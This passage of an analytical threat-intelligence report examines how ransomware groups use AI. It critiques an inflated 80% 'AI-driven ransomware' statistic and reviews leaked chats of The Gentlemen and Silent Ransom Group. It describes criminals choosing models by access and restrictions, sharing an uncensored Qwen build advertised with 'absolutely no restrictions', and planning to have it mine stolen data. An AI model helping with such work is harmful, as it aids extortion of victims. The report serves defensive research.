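| Median time from first entry to hand-over to a second group | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) | Kutscher |
| Median time an intruder goes undetected | 11 days | 14 days (2025) | Kutscher |
| Ransomware attacks that began with an earlier intruder's access | 15% | 30% (2025) | Kutscher |
| Ransomware's share of all breaches | 44% | 48% (to October 2025) | Verizon |
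| Malicious breaches described as AI-enabled | About 16%, implied by the reported rise | One in four (July 2026 report) | IBM |

Criminals cut the time to hand over access from eight hours to 22 seconds by cooperating more closely, which doesn't require AI. The intruders who get in first now often install the second group's malware themselves. In 2022 they were more likely to sell the access on a forum, and the buyer needed time to arrive. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-overs between groups appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

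Intruders also went undetected for longer in 2025. In spying cases they went undetected for a median of 122 days, which probably raised the overall figure. Kutscher attributes the increase to attackers getting better at evading defences. Whether attacks appear to be getting faster or slower therefore depends on which part of the attack the firm times.

Mandiant and IBM seem to disagree about AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and technical failures. Mandiant did find that attackers used AI in some break-ins. For example, one password-stealing program looked for AI tools on the infected machine and used them to search for files.

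The Ponemon Institute conducted the IBM study, which IBM says covers 602 breached organisations from March 2025 onwards. IBM and Mandiant use different definitions. One well-written email can make a breach "AI-enabled", but few breaches would not have happened without AI. Victims also seldom know what software their attacker used. Mandiant's judgement comes from investigators who examined the machines, so it deserves more weight on what caused a break-in, though the investigators would also miss a chatbot's help with an email.

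Mandiant's and Verizon's data end before 2026, when forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, so neither dataset can confirm or contradict Anthropic's recent cases.

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed a much larger share of recorded ransomware events to criminals using AI: 80.83%, or 2,272 out of 2,811. Two of the paper's four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at the security firm Safe Security.

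They had not examined those attacks one by one for signs of AI. The 2,272 is exactly the total for eight groups they considered users of AI, so they counted every attack by those groups. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of recorded ransomware events in 2023 and 2024, but it equals the 2024 total for just ten groups in a later table.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled? | Source cited for the group's use of AI |
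|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government overview of the group |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government overview |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| Black Basta | 189 | Yes | US government overview |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government overview |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's account of stopping the group |
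| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Notice about one victim |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Check Point Research report on its use of AI |

The famous percentage is therefore the share of the ten groups' attacks that eight of them carried out. The later table also labels all ten groups "AI-associated", so the same method would give 100%. FunkSec is the only group with a source about its own use of AI, and its 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total. Even 2.6% would be too high if FunkSec didn't use AI in every attack.

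The leaked chats can be used to check two of the paper's examples. The paper counts all of Black Basta's 2024 attacks, but analysts who read the group's chats from most of that year describe only a handful of uses of ChatGPT, one of them during a live intrusion. The paper also gives Conti as an example of AI-powered reconnaissance, but Conti's chats end before ChatGPT came out and show people doing that work from written manuals.

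The number spread anyway. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security trade site, that AI had "powered" all 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security researchers then sharply criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and said it claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, including groups he monitored himself. He also pointed out that it called the Emotet malware AI-driven, although Emotet had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins said he laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that MIT Sloan took the paper off its site and posted a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. The school also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven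 ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. The second point is a large concession, since the paper had presented its percentage as a measurement.

### Who gains from which number

Beaumont thought the MIT paper read like marketing. Safe Security did stand to gain from it, because the paper urges executives to adopt AI-powered cyber risk management, the kind of product the firm sells.

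Verizon has a milder version of the same problem. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its annual report, claims that attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The report's analysis of banned accounts doesn't measure that time, and it concludes that AI is mainly automating and scaling techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Verizon sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the more alarming claim.

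A dramatic case of misuse can make an AI company's model look powerful and the company look vigilant, especially if it ends with a ban. But it also shows that criminals got useful work out of the product, so the company has reason to leave out some failures. Google, which owns Mandiant, sells both AI models and security services. Mandiant's remark about 2025 goes against the interest of Google's security business, though it suits the business that sells Gemini.

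The companies' findings are also not fully independent. Verizon got its data on the 793 accounts from Anthropic and thanks two of the three people who wrote the study of 832 accounts. Both found that attackers mostly ask for familiar techniques, but this counts as one finding because both drew on the same company's customers.

The more trustworthy figures are those that a company had little reason to exaggerate or that come straight from its logs. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move through networks, or that people still chose the targets. Verizon's flat phishing figure is also among the more trustworthy. The counts of 17 organisations extorted in 2025 and 14 that the activist entered are minimums based on identifiable victims. The rise in risk scores and IBM's one-in-four figure depend much more on how someone classified the cases.

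## The Gentlemen, November 2025 to April 2026: a group chat that discusses AI models

AI companies can see what attackers ask their models, but not what attackers tell colleagues about the answers. The leaked chats of The Gentlemen show some of these conversations. Members recommend models to one another, complain about bad advice and wonder what a model could do with stolen files.

The group began as a team of Qilin affiliates. On 22 July 2025 its leader, known on forums as hastalamuerte, publicly accused Qilin's operators of failing to pay him $48,000, according to Ransom-ISAC, a community of ransomware researchers. He then launched his own brand. The security firm Trend Micro was investigating the group's attacks in August, and the group began naming victims on a leak site in September. Check Point Research thinks hastalamuerte is also zeta88, the administrator in the chats. KELA describes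 hastalamuerte as an access broker, because members wait for him to supply access to networks.

*Who Runs the Ransomware Group 'The Gentlemen?'* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the 90% share for affiliates quickly attracted skilled hackers. Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior*, a study of 15 of the group's intrusions, reports that the leak site listed fewer than 20 new victims a month in late 2025 and an average of over 75 a month in early 2026. By mid-May, KELA had counted 328 victims for the year, a tenth of all victims that ransomware groups claimed worldwide and fewer than only Qilin's total. LevelBlue's *A Closer Look at The Gentlemen's Alleged Leak* gives 352 by 10 May.

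These figures come from the group's own site, so they leave out victims who paid quickly and may include false claims. *Nvidia ransom demand* (Naprys, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the group started a countdown on a ransom demand to the chipmaker Nvidia without showing any proof of a break-in.

### What leaked and what is missing

On 2 May 2026 the company that hosted the group's chat server disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Two days later zeta88 confirmed on a forum that outsiders had part of the chats and blamed the hosting company. A seller asked $10,000 for the data, then gave some of it away on 8 May. Ransom-ISAC dated the first sale post to 5 May and questioned how zeta88 could have responded a day earlier. KELA found an advertisement from 4 May, which mostly explains the timing.

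The published part holds 3,366 messages in 22 rooms, written from nine accounts. Gurucul, another security firm, counts 23 rooms. Ransom-ISAC's tallies by person and by month both add up to 3,733, probably because some messages appear more than once in the files. By those tallies, zeta88 wrote half of the messages. Only 69 messages date from November and December, so the record mostly covers January 2026 onward.

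Ransom-ISAC identified 66 victims in the chats and compares that number with the roughly 400 the group had named publicly, which gives about 16%. But only eight of the 66 were on the public list. Some of the other 58 may be missing because they paid, and Ransom-ISAC based its weakest identifications on little more than the name of a company's firewall.

At least 15 rooms are missing, including the ones for tools, phishing and choosing targets. This limits what the leak can show about AI, since members would discuss new tools in the tools room. But Check Point Research describes messages from the tools and target rooms, so the two teams may have worked from different copies. Check Point's copy was about 44 megabytes, and the seller claimed to have 16 gigabytes.

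LevelBlue treats the data as an unverified lead. That seems too cautious for the chats, since zeta88 admitted the leak, though Ransom-ISAC notes that the leaker could have removed or inserted individual messages. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Leak Analysis (Part 2)* (2026) examines a further package, which contains nothing on AI but shows that the group opened 12 new accounts on its storage server between 3 January and 21 March. This fits the jump in chat traffic from 31 messages in December to 1,176 in January.

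### What members used AI for

The analysts describe about ten exchanges about AI, which fall into seven uses.

| Use | Date | Who | Adoption stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to victims | Undated | zeta88 | Trial, perhaps routine use |
| Looking up technical questions | March 2026 and undated | zeta88, Wick | Probably routine for zeta88, trial for Wick |
| Coding a management panel | Probably January 2026 | zeta88 | In-house building |
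| Drawing the group's logo | Undated | Unknown | One finished job |
| Running an uncensored model | 7 April 2026 | qbit | First mention |
| Decrypting a firewall's settings | 15 April 2026 | zeta88 | First mention |
| Sorting stolen data | 17 April 2026 | Protagor | First mention |

zeta88 told a colleague that GPT or Claude would write messages to victims for him. Ransom-ISAC concludes from his casual tone that this was established practice, but tone is weak evidence. The one negotiation that leaked at length had a deadline of 29 November, and the group's side of it contains sentences such as "We will never confirm that we was attack you." A chatbot would not have written that, so at least one negotiator was still writing his own English in late 2025. Members also kept a translation website open while they worked. Affiliates run their own negotiations, so zeta88's advice may not have changed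 what most victims received.

Ransom-ISAC also expects AI-written messages to reduce the group's need for English speakers. This is plausible for letters but not for phone calls. In December 2025, a forum user whom Ransom-ISAC tentatively links to the group was still advertising for people to call American companies.

Members used AI for mundane look-ups. zeta88 told affiliates to ask an AI model about the inner workings of a firewall brand before asking in the chat. A screenshot shows a chatbot explaining, in Russian, how an administrator can email every user of Jira, a program that companies use to track work. An intruder could use that to threaten a victim's whole staff at once. In late March, Protagor, one of the affiliates, was inside a victim's copy of Jira. But an office administrator might ask the same question, so there is no reason for a model to refuse it. Forum members had also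 mostly valued AI for requests that look innocent.

The logo is the only use that can be confirmed without relying on anyone's claims, because the image file records ChatGPT as the program that made it. Conti had used a designer for similar work, so using ChatGPT did save the group something, but the saving is unrelated to breaking into networks.

### The panel built in three days

zeta88 said that he had built the group's management panel in three days by vibe coding. Affiliates use it much as LockBit's affiliates used theirs, to manage victims and prepare attacks.

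The published analyses don't date his remark. Ransom-ISAC's log shows him starting a panel for the group's operations on 3 January and handing out access on 14 January. If this was the same panel, it took 11 days to get from an idea to a tool colleagues could use, and coding took under a third of that time. Hughes and colleagues also saw forum members begin coding with Claude in large numbers in January 2026. The head of a leading ransomware brand would then have taken up AI coding at about the same time as the amateurs on the forums.

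*Tables Turn on 'The Gentlemen' RaaS Gang With Data Leak* (Nelson, 2026) reports that zeta88 warned that people still had to understand everything and "think like crazy", because the models were "all dumb (even if smart)". Check Point Research and KELA report the same warning, that the user must be able to guide and correct the code. zeta88 could do this because he also writes the group's ransomware. His experience matches that of the forum members who found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already code.

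How much AI helped is hard to measure, because nobody built the same panel without it and the three-day figure is zeta88's own. If an experienced programmer would have needed a month, using AI saved zeta88 $5,000 to $10,000, based on what Conti's Mango said good coders earned. That is less than the $19,000 that would be his share of the $190,000 ransom in the leaked files. He may have benefited more from not having to find a programmer, check that he wasn't an informer and keep him working, which had taken up much of Conti's managers' time.

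### An uncensored model and a pile of stolen files

On 7 April qbit, who looked for vulnerable devices and passed on new tools, shared a link to an uncensored version of the Chinese model Qwen 3.5. The link came with text that reads like an advertisement and includes the phrase "absolutely no restrictions". Nobody reports having run the model in the published messages.

Ten days later, Protagor suggested renting graphics processors online and having an uncensored Qwen model go through the hundreds of gigabytes of data the group had from one victim. KELA says he wanted the model to find login panels and work out routes into other systems. It would also have saved people the slow work of finding documents they could threaten to publish. But he admitted, "I have no idea how to do that".

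Ransom-ISAC's milestone chart shows the group renting processors in April. The report's text describes only a proposal to do so, as does Check Point Research, so the chart is probably wrong.

According to Check Point Research, a member called quant already had a powerful server with a top-end graphics card, which he used to guess passwords. A compressed version of the model that qbit shared would probably have run on it. But the group lacked someone who knew how to connect a model to a large collection of files and had time to do it during a busy month of attacks.

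The chats end on 30 April, 13 days after the proposal, so they can't show whether anyone followed it up. By October, SOCRadar had found affiliates of the brand using AI agents in intrusions.

### How members chose between models

zeta88 had clear preferences. For coding and technical questions he rated DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, all Chinese models, along with one that Check Point Research calls "Emi". This is probably ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, which appears in KELA's list. On 8 February he shared a list of Chinese models and suggested that the group use more of them. For letters to victims he recommended GPT and Claude. KELA concludes that members picked different models for different jobs, as many office workers do.

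In the published messages, the members don't explain why they prefer Chinese models. Access may be part of the reason, since all the members wrote in Russian and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers its service in Russia. Forum members also believed that American AI companies were helping the police. Price could matter too, because several of the Chinese companies run free chat websites.

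Ransom-ISAC sees a progression from commercial services to models that members run themselves, which would leave no record with any company. The evidence is one shared link and one proposal. The models that zeta88 praised in February were available as ordinary online services, whose providers can keep records of what users ask. Anthropic and OpenAI would see little of this group's technical work. The Chinese companies would see more, but the main published studies of banned accounts come from American firms.

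None of the published messages mentions a dark AI service. In 2023, Black Basta's leader told his people to find WormGPT, while the members of The Gentlemen went straight to mainstream models or, in qbit's case, to a free download. This is consistent with the decline of such services on the forums.

### A complaint from inside a victim's network

On 14 March Wick, an affiliate who carried out intrusions, was working on a network of more than 600 machines with antivirus software installed. He had asked an AI model for help. "Nothing works," he wrote, and complained, in cruder words, that its advice was useless.

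Wick didn't name the model or the question in the published excerpt, so the failure could have come from a weak model, a poor description of the problem or a partial refusal. On 17 March he was still working on a network of that size. When ChatGPT saved an intrusion for Black Basta, the attacker needed only a letter in fluent English. Wick needed a diagnosis of an unfamiliar network, which is hard to get from a chatbot that has only what the user types in to work from.

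His complaint also shows that an affiliate tried to use AI during a live attack, which is a more advanced stage of adoption than chatting about models, although the tool failed.

### Four readings of the same messages

Ransom-ISAC found no evidence of AI-made malware, automated exploitation of flaws or AI-driven movement through networks. It says AI helped with language, data and negotiation while people did the hacking. KELA describes "practical and selective" use and lists coding first. Check Point Research says members had clearly used AI to write code but had only talked about their plans for stolen data. Sophos reports only "potential use of AI", particularly DeepSeek, and says it is unclear how members used it.

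These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a management panel isn't malware and nobody claims that AI was used to break into anything. But Ransom-ISAC leaves out the AI-built panel, the group's best-documented use of AI. Check Point Research and KELA therefore give the better account of what members had achieved, while Ransom-ISAC is more useful for dates.

The finding of no AI-made malware covers only the chat rooms that leaked. zeta88, who wrote the ransomware, liked coding with AI and could have used a model on the encryption software without telling anyone.

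AI comes up far more often in this chat than in the Black Basta leak. Analysts describe about ten AI-related exchanges in The Gentlemen's 3,366 messages, or roughly one per 340. They describe a similar number in Black Basta's 196,045 messages, or about one per 20,000. The comparison is crude because nobody has published a full count for either group, and by 2026 analysts were looking for AI. But the gap is probably too wide for these limitations to explain all of it.

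### What other tools and people cost

Prices in the chats give a sense of what AI had to compete with.

| Item | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to disable one leading security product | About $5,000 | A member mentioned it; no reported purchase |
| Source code for a remote-control system built on legitimate software | 15,000 | zeta88 mocked the price |
| Program for checking companies' remote-login devices | $700 | A forum seller advertised it |
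| Payment to Kunder, a collaborator who built tools | About $1,400 | zeta88 paid it in February 2026 |
| Payments to freelancers | About $1,000 each | Four payments, including Kunder's |

On 21 January Wick wrote that the group could now disable all but one of the top security products. Eight minutes later mAst3r replied that a tool for that one existed too, but cost about $5,000. This was a lot of money for affiliates. In April qbit wrote that he needed to make at least 10,000 in two months, so the tool would have cost him half of that.

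The $1,400 payment to Kunder is harder to interpret. Ransom-ISAC suggests that it was an advance, a retainer or a flat fee, and zeta88 said it was for developing their common cause. It was a small sum for Kunder, whose account at a cryptocurrency exchange took in about $229,000 between September 2025 and May 2026. If it was a fee for programming, it roughly shows what the group paid for a piece of development work. Three days of zeta88 working with a chatbot would then be a fair substitute for that work.

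The analysts report no spending on AI. Any member could start using a free chatbot the same day without asking zeta88, whereas at Black Basta the leader had to buy ChatGPT accounts and hand them out. But when a tool is free, no manager is pushing to get value for money he spent on it, and nobody in the published messages had the job of making AI useful to the group.

### Tools against security software spread faster

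ESET's *Killing me gently* (2026) reports that the core team builds and maintains a set of tools for disabling security software and supplies them to affiliates. ESET had suspected this since February, and the leak confirmed it. The main tool has at least eight variants, each using a different flawed or malicious driver, a small program that Windows gives deep access to the machine. When researchers publish a demonstration of a new technique, the group often has a working version within days.

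Most ransomware brands leave this work to their affiliates. Security Affairs' *Inside GentleKiller* quotes ESET's view that a ready-made set "materially lowers the entry barrier". Sophos found each of the two most common variants of the tools in six of the 15 intrusions it examined, and one attacker tried three variants against the same security product.

The group went from first mentioning this tool to using it routinely in days or weeks, and many affiliates then shared it. Like the software flaws that Black Basta discussed, the technique had an obvious purpose, and zeta88 distributed the result. The group's use of AI remained a matter of individual habit over at least four months. The analysts don't report any AI feature in the panel, and zeta88 told affiliates to ask a chatbot themselves.

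### Did AI bring in more victims?

The number of victims on the leak site jumped in January 2026, the month when zeta88 probably built his panel, but there are better explanations than AI. Sophos attributes the jump to more affiliates joining, which agrees with the new accounts on the storage server. The group also had many ways into networks. It claimed a database of about 14,700 firewalls it had already exploited, though Ransom-ISAC warns that this may be a boast. The leaked list covers 98 devices, and the flaw that members mainly relied on has a catalogue number from 2024.

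Eli Smadja of Check Point told Nelson that the group owed its output to a clear division of work and to an administrator who had been an affiliate himself. Smadja didn't mention AI among the reasons.

The group kept growing after the leak. Sophos counted 169 new victims in July 2026, bringing the total to 683 by the end of the month. *The Gentlemen Overtakes Qilin as Most Prolific Ransomware Threat* (Palmer, 2026) cites ReliaQuest's figure of 300 incidents over three months, the most of any group.

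In the intrusions that Sophos studied, the median time from the first observed activity to encryption was about two days. Attackers mostly used ordinary administration tools. One attacker tried a file-copying program, switched to a backup program 25 minutes later, adjusted its settings several times and finished with a third program. That looks like a person working through a problem by hand, though Sophos' data would not show whether the attacker was consulting a chatbot on their own computer.

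Adoption of AI therefore did not reach the last stage, a visible effect on results. The panel may well have helped zeta88 serve a growing number of affiliates, but he would have needed some kind of panel anyway.

### Studying Black Basta's leaked chats

Members of The Gentlemen also read Black Basta's leaked messages to copy its methods. According to KELA, which gives the fullest account, they examined screenshots to work out how Black Basta had sent its fraudulent emails, including whether it had written to victims from outside or taken over employees' mailboxes and emailed their colleagues from there. The screenshots showed a routine in which an attacker got into a mailbox, checked the company's revenue, looked for its remote-login pages and tried the stolen passwords on them. In one exchange, a Black Basta member had rejected stock templates in favour of short notes that sounded as if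 a colleague had written them.

Check Point Research reports that members discussed how Black Basta had obtained the certificates that make Windows trust a program. Black Basta had bought some, and had allegedly also searched for other companies' certificates and tried to guess the passwords protecting them. The Gentlemen thought they could reuse that method, but the published messages don't show whether they succeeded.

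The group got further with the email methods. KELA reports that it experimented with stolen mailboxes, both to send fraudulent messages and to pressure victims. One leaked screenshot shows a threatening message that contained patients' medical details. The group may have come up with these ideas on its own, so the order of events doesn't prove that it copied Black Basta.

Ransom-ISAC draws a much stronger conclusion from some of the same material, assessing with "moderate-high confidence" that The Gentlemen is a successor to Black Basta. One reason is that members had screenshots of conversations on Black Basta's chat server from September to November 2023. Ransom-ISAC argues that they must have had access to the server or known someone who did. But in February 2025 a leaker published logs covering those months, so anyone could have read the conversations. Ransom-ISAC also treats the name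 of Tinker, a Black Basta negotiator, as a sign of shared staff, but in this leak the name appears in the same old conversations.

Other evidence points to some personal contact, including a message from someone who said he was working through targets that had belonged to a man whom members associated with Black Basta. But in January quant had to ask whether that man was Black Basta, which would be an odd question if The Gentlemen were a successor to that group. The founder's documented background is with Qilin. KELA's simpler reading, that members used the leak as a playbook, explains most of the evidence.

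If KELA is right, a group can learn another's methods from leaked chats even if the two share no staff. It is unclear how soon The Gentlemen's members read Black Basta's logs. The logs had been public for nine months when The Gentlemen's chats begin, and the analysts don't date the discussions, so members may have read them much earlier. They were interested in phishing, passwords and certificates, but no analyst reports any interest in the ChatGPT episodes in the same logs.

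Smadja doubts that other groups will learn much from The Gentlemen's leak, since nothing in it "reveals a secret formula or unique technical advantage". This is certainly true of the published messages about AI, from which a rival would learn little more than that zeta88 likes DeepSeek and checks its code.

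## Silent Ransom Group, 2025–2026: a group that relied on phone calls and hired people

Silent Ransom Group made its money in 2026 mainly by phoning law firms. Security firms also call it Luna Moth, Chatty Spider and UNC3753. It has been active since at least March 2022, according to *Seeking Counsel* (Reams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's Mandiant. EclecticIQ, quoted by the security firm Anvilogic, considers the group very likely linked to the people behind BazarCall, a campaign of fraudulent emails and phone calls that began in 2021 and led to infections with Conti and Ryuk. Mandiant saw the group use a LockBit encryption program in 2022. The group has since concentrated on stealing data and threatening to publish it.

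### What outsiders have confirmed

The archive appeared in early October 2026 on a site called "The Luna Moth Files", with no explanation of who posted it or why. It holds thousands of messages from August 2025 to September 2026. Martin, who reviewed them for The Record, found apparent records of real extortion mixed with abandoned plans, boasting and violent fantasies. Members discussed kidnapping executives and recruiting American sailors to spy on nuclear submarines, but nothing in the archive shows that they did either.

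Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in the leaked chats to known extortions by the group, but cautioned that it could not "speak to the totality of claims" in the archive. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026), an alert dated 26 May, describes the same methods as the chats, but a forger could have copied them because the alert came out four months before the leak. The payment addresses are stronger evidence because victims usually keep them private. They suggest the archive came from people with access to the group's real payment records, but they don't show that the sums written beside each victim are correct.

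### How the group gets in

An attack often starts with a short email about an invoice, with no link or attachment. Reams and colleagues think its main purpose is to worry the recipient, who is then more willing to trust a call from someone claiming to be in the firm's IT department. The group finds names and phone numbers on firms' websites. The caller persuades the employee to share their screen or install a commercial remote-access program. The FBI says antivirus products are unlikely to flag the intrusion.

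*Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (Palmer, 2026) describes Check Point's analysis of the leaked files. Callers work from scripts that cover common reactions, including suspicion. One member keeps the victim calm on the phone while another operates the computer, and the two coordinate in a group chat. Check Point qualified its conclusions with "if authentic".

In many of Mandiant's cases, the attackers went from first contact to extortion in a single working day. In some recent cases, they began searching for and copying data within an hour. The ransom email often arrived within 30 minutes after they left. In one case, though, a caller spoke to the same person five times over three days.

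The group can work this fast because it skips much of a normal ransomware attack. *Ransomware in focus* (Steen, 2026), from the response firm S-RM, explains that a law partner's computer and the shared drives it can reach may already hold enough sensitive data to extort the whole firm. The intruders therefore have little need to spread through the network. They also don't have to get an encryption program past endpoint detection software, something Conti had a whole team testing for.

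Over the years the group changed its cover story more than its technology. Its early emails claimed that the recipient owed money for a subscription and gave a number to call. According to Mandiant, the group switched to posing as IT staff around March 2025, about a year after Black Basta began making similar calls. Black Basta's chats had leaked weeks earlier, but Silent Ransom Group could have learned the method without them, because Rapid7 had publicly described the calls in 2024.

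If the call fails, the group may send someone to the office. According to the FBI, the visitor claims to need a copy or backup of the computer and plugs in a storage device. Mandiant thought in June that such visits were probably the group's work, but it had little forensic evidence and no extortion had followed. In one negotiation in the chats, a law firm's representative said that someone had entered its New York office and copied files onto a flash drive. The firm's executives had authorised $1 million to settle, but they wanted proof that every copy would be destroyed.

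Mishcon de Reya's *Silent Ransom, social engineering and cyber extortion* (2026) calls the attacks "deliberately low-tech", but the group's hosting was more advanced. Hackread's *Silent Ransom Group Uses Fast Flux Botnet* reports that the group hid its leak sites behind a network of infected machines, which kept changing the address visitors connected to. The group could evidently use complicated technology when it needed to, or pay someone who could.

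### Finding people to send

In the chats, "agents" are people the group recruited to visit offices, not AI agents. The group found them through paid Telegram advertisements that looked like ordinary job listings for nightclub promotion, courier work or security. The advertisements seem to have targeted Russian speakers. It is unclear whether every recruit knew what the job was, and one member suggested explaining the scheme fully only to people the group trusted.

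In February 2026 the apparent leader estimated that one in ten recruits was usable and called this the operation's "conversion" rate. Some recruits took the money and disappeared, and others backed out at the office entrance. A list of recruits by code number and city includes a 17-year-old, marked as underage but ready to work. The name of one channel suggests that a recruit had been caught in Chicago.

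Members also discussed equipment, and Martin's account allows a rough placing of each item on the adoption stages.

| Item | Purpose | Furthest stage shown |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access software | Operating a victim's computer | Routine use |
| Telegram advertisements | Finding recruits | Routine use |
| Forgers' services | Apparently false identity documents | Purchase |
| Card printer, $3,200 | Making identity cards in-house | On a shopping list |
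| Smart glasses | Filming inside an office | First mention |
| Masks modelled on real lawyers | Impersonation | First mention |

The services the group used routinely were all cheap and needed no special skill. The more exotic ideas did not get past discussion, at least in the published messages. A member also proposed getting past reception by delivering pizza, but nothing shows that anyone tried it.

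### The $200 million

The group tracked victims like sales leads, moving them from "chat" to "offer", "contract" and finally "gold". In one negotiation, members mocked an opening offer of $100,000 as "missing a zero". The logged amounts rose in steps to $3.5 million, and the deal closed at $6 million.

The group counted about $200 million in settlements from the dozens of firms that reached the "gold" stage. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives a more exact claim of $207 million from 27 law firms in six months. That would be about $7.7 million per firm, more than seven times the average payment of $1,025,278 that Coveware saw in the third quarter of 2026. The total would equal a quarter of all the ransoms that Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2025.

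Outside reports support a smaller sum. In August, Karpmyr (2026), in *Dyr nota vid cyberattacker mot internationella advokatbyråer*, wrote that hackers who attacked international law firms had received at least $50 million so far that year, citing the publication Non-billable. That total isn't limited to this group. Antipov (2026), in *$20 миллионов за три дня*, relays media reports that one large American firm paid the group $20 million within three days, though the firm confirmed only that an incident had happened. Steen says the group often opened with seven- or eight-figure demands but settled for much less in a number of S-RM's cases.

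Tens of millions of dollars is therefore plausible, and $200 million is possible but unproven. The public total is bound to be too low because these victims were paying for secrecy. The group's total may be too high, since "gold" could mean an agreed price rather than money received.

The payment rate is also uncertain. About 50 organisations appear in the records, so if 27 law firms paid, more than half of the victims did, whereas nearly 80% of Coveware's incidents ended without payment. But the records may include only victims who had started talking to the group. The leak site lists many others, and Hackread puts its total at close to 100 by the start of June.

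### Did the members use AI?

No published analysis of the archive appears to address whether members discussed AI, automated calling or translation software. That doesn't mean they never did. Analysts described about one AI-related exchange per 340 messages in The Gentlemen's chats and one per 20,000 in Black Basta's. An archive of 5,000 messages would contain about 15 such exchanges at the first rate and probably none at the second, and a news story about kidnapping plots could easily omit 15 exchanges about AI.

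The FBI and Mandiant don't mention AI in their accounts of the attacks either, though neither would see a translation program on a caller's own screen.

Mandiant reproduces an extortion email from the group that threatens consequences "in case of ignorance or no agreement", which a current chatbot would be unlikely to write. This is only weak evidence that the group wrote without AI, since it may have kept an old template that worked. By contrast, the administrator of The Gentlemen recommended GPT and Claude for writing to victims.

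The clearest sign of AI use comes from outside the leak. Anvilogic, summarizing EclecticIQ's research, says the group used a commercial customer-support platform to put AI-powered chatbots on its phishing pages. The group could therefore get AI as a feature of a rented product, without needing a prompt engineer or an uncensored model. The summary doesn't show how many victims used the chatbots or whether the chatbots helped the group.

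### What would automation add?

If a quarter of the claimed settlements were real, the group earned about $50 million in six months with phones, ordinary office software and unreliable recruits. Automation could still be useful to criminals, but how much this group would gain from it depends on what was limiting its income.

The number of rich law firms may limit the group. Coveware forecasts that the campaign will have affected most of the Am Law 100, the highest-grossing American law firms, by the time it ends. An automated caller could reach many more small firms, but the number of firms able to pay millions would stay the same.

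The group also depended on victims trusting that payment would buy silence. In its extortion email, it promised that communications would stay private "before and after the agreement", and in July Steen knew of no case in which it had broken its word after a settlement. The leak then identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet. A better calling tool would not restore that trust. Coveware expects that some groups may now go back to simpler tactics with more predictable results.

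The shortage of usable recruits suggests the opposite, because a business that has to discard nine recruits in ten has an obvious reason to replace them with software. But an AI voice can't carry a storage device into an office, so the one-in-ten figure is weak evidence about the jobs that AI could most easily take over. AI could still reduce the need for recruits indirectly, because the FBI says the group makes visits when a call fails, and more persuasive calls would mean fewer visits.

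Reducing risk is probably a better reason to automate than saving money. A recruit can steal from the group or talk to the FBI, and the leaders worried enough about both to discuss tracking their recruits. The savings would be small by comparison with ransoms. If advertising for, paying and testing each recruit cost $5,000, a usable one would cost $50,000, which is less than 1% of the average claimed settlement and an eighth of the median payment that Coveware reports. Callers have also been cheap, at least for Conti.

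The second person on each call, who searches folders and copies files, may be easier to replace than the first, because an AI agent could in principle do that work. If the group is short of trained staff, using an agent in that role would let the same people handle more calls. Steen thinks the rise in victims during 2026 may mean that the group had expanded its staff or resources, which suggests that labour had been limiting it.

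BushidoToken (2026) argues in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* that leading ransomware affiliates have mostly not adopted AI agents because their manual methods already work, they buy access from brokers, and agents are expensive, error-prone and likely to leave records with an AI company. Silent Ransom Group's manual methods also work, but the group doesn't buy access. It talks its own way into each firm, which takes up much of its labour, so it has more to gain from automating entry than an affiliate who buys access. BushidoToken also argues that private use of AI models to help human operators is "virtually invisible" to investigators, so the group may be using AI more than anyone has noticed.

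In the messages Martin describes, members responded to unreliable recruits by setting paid test assignments and talking about forming a "punishment" group to intimidate people who cheated them.

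## Exposed servers, autumn 2026: records of AI agents at work in intrusions

While Silent Ransom Group was hiring people to visit law offices, other attackers were using AI agents inside victims' networks. Some left records of this on publicly accessible servers, and from August to November 2026 security firms published what they found there.

The records exist because coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor keep a log of each session on the machine where they run. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Cisco Talos collected many such logs from attackers' computers. An attacker who rents a server for an agent and forgets to secure it can expose months of work at once.

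Leaked chats mostly show people talking about a tool, while session logs show them using it. A log would include both the question that Wick of The Gentlemen asked his AI model and the answer he called useless, so logs are better evidence of trial and routine use. They are weaker evidence of the earlier stages of adoption, because nobody tells an agent why he chose it over a rival or whether his boss agreed to pay for it. A log also usually covers only one person's work, and the logs come from people careless enough to leave a server open. An agent's reports of success can be wrong, so analysts have to check these reports against the stolen data.

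### The seven servers

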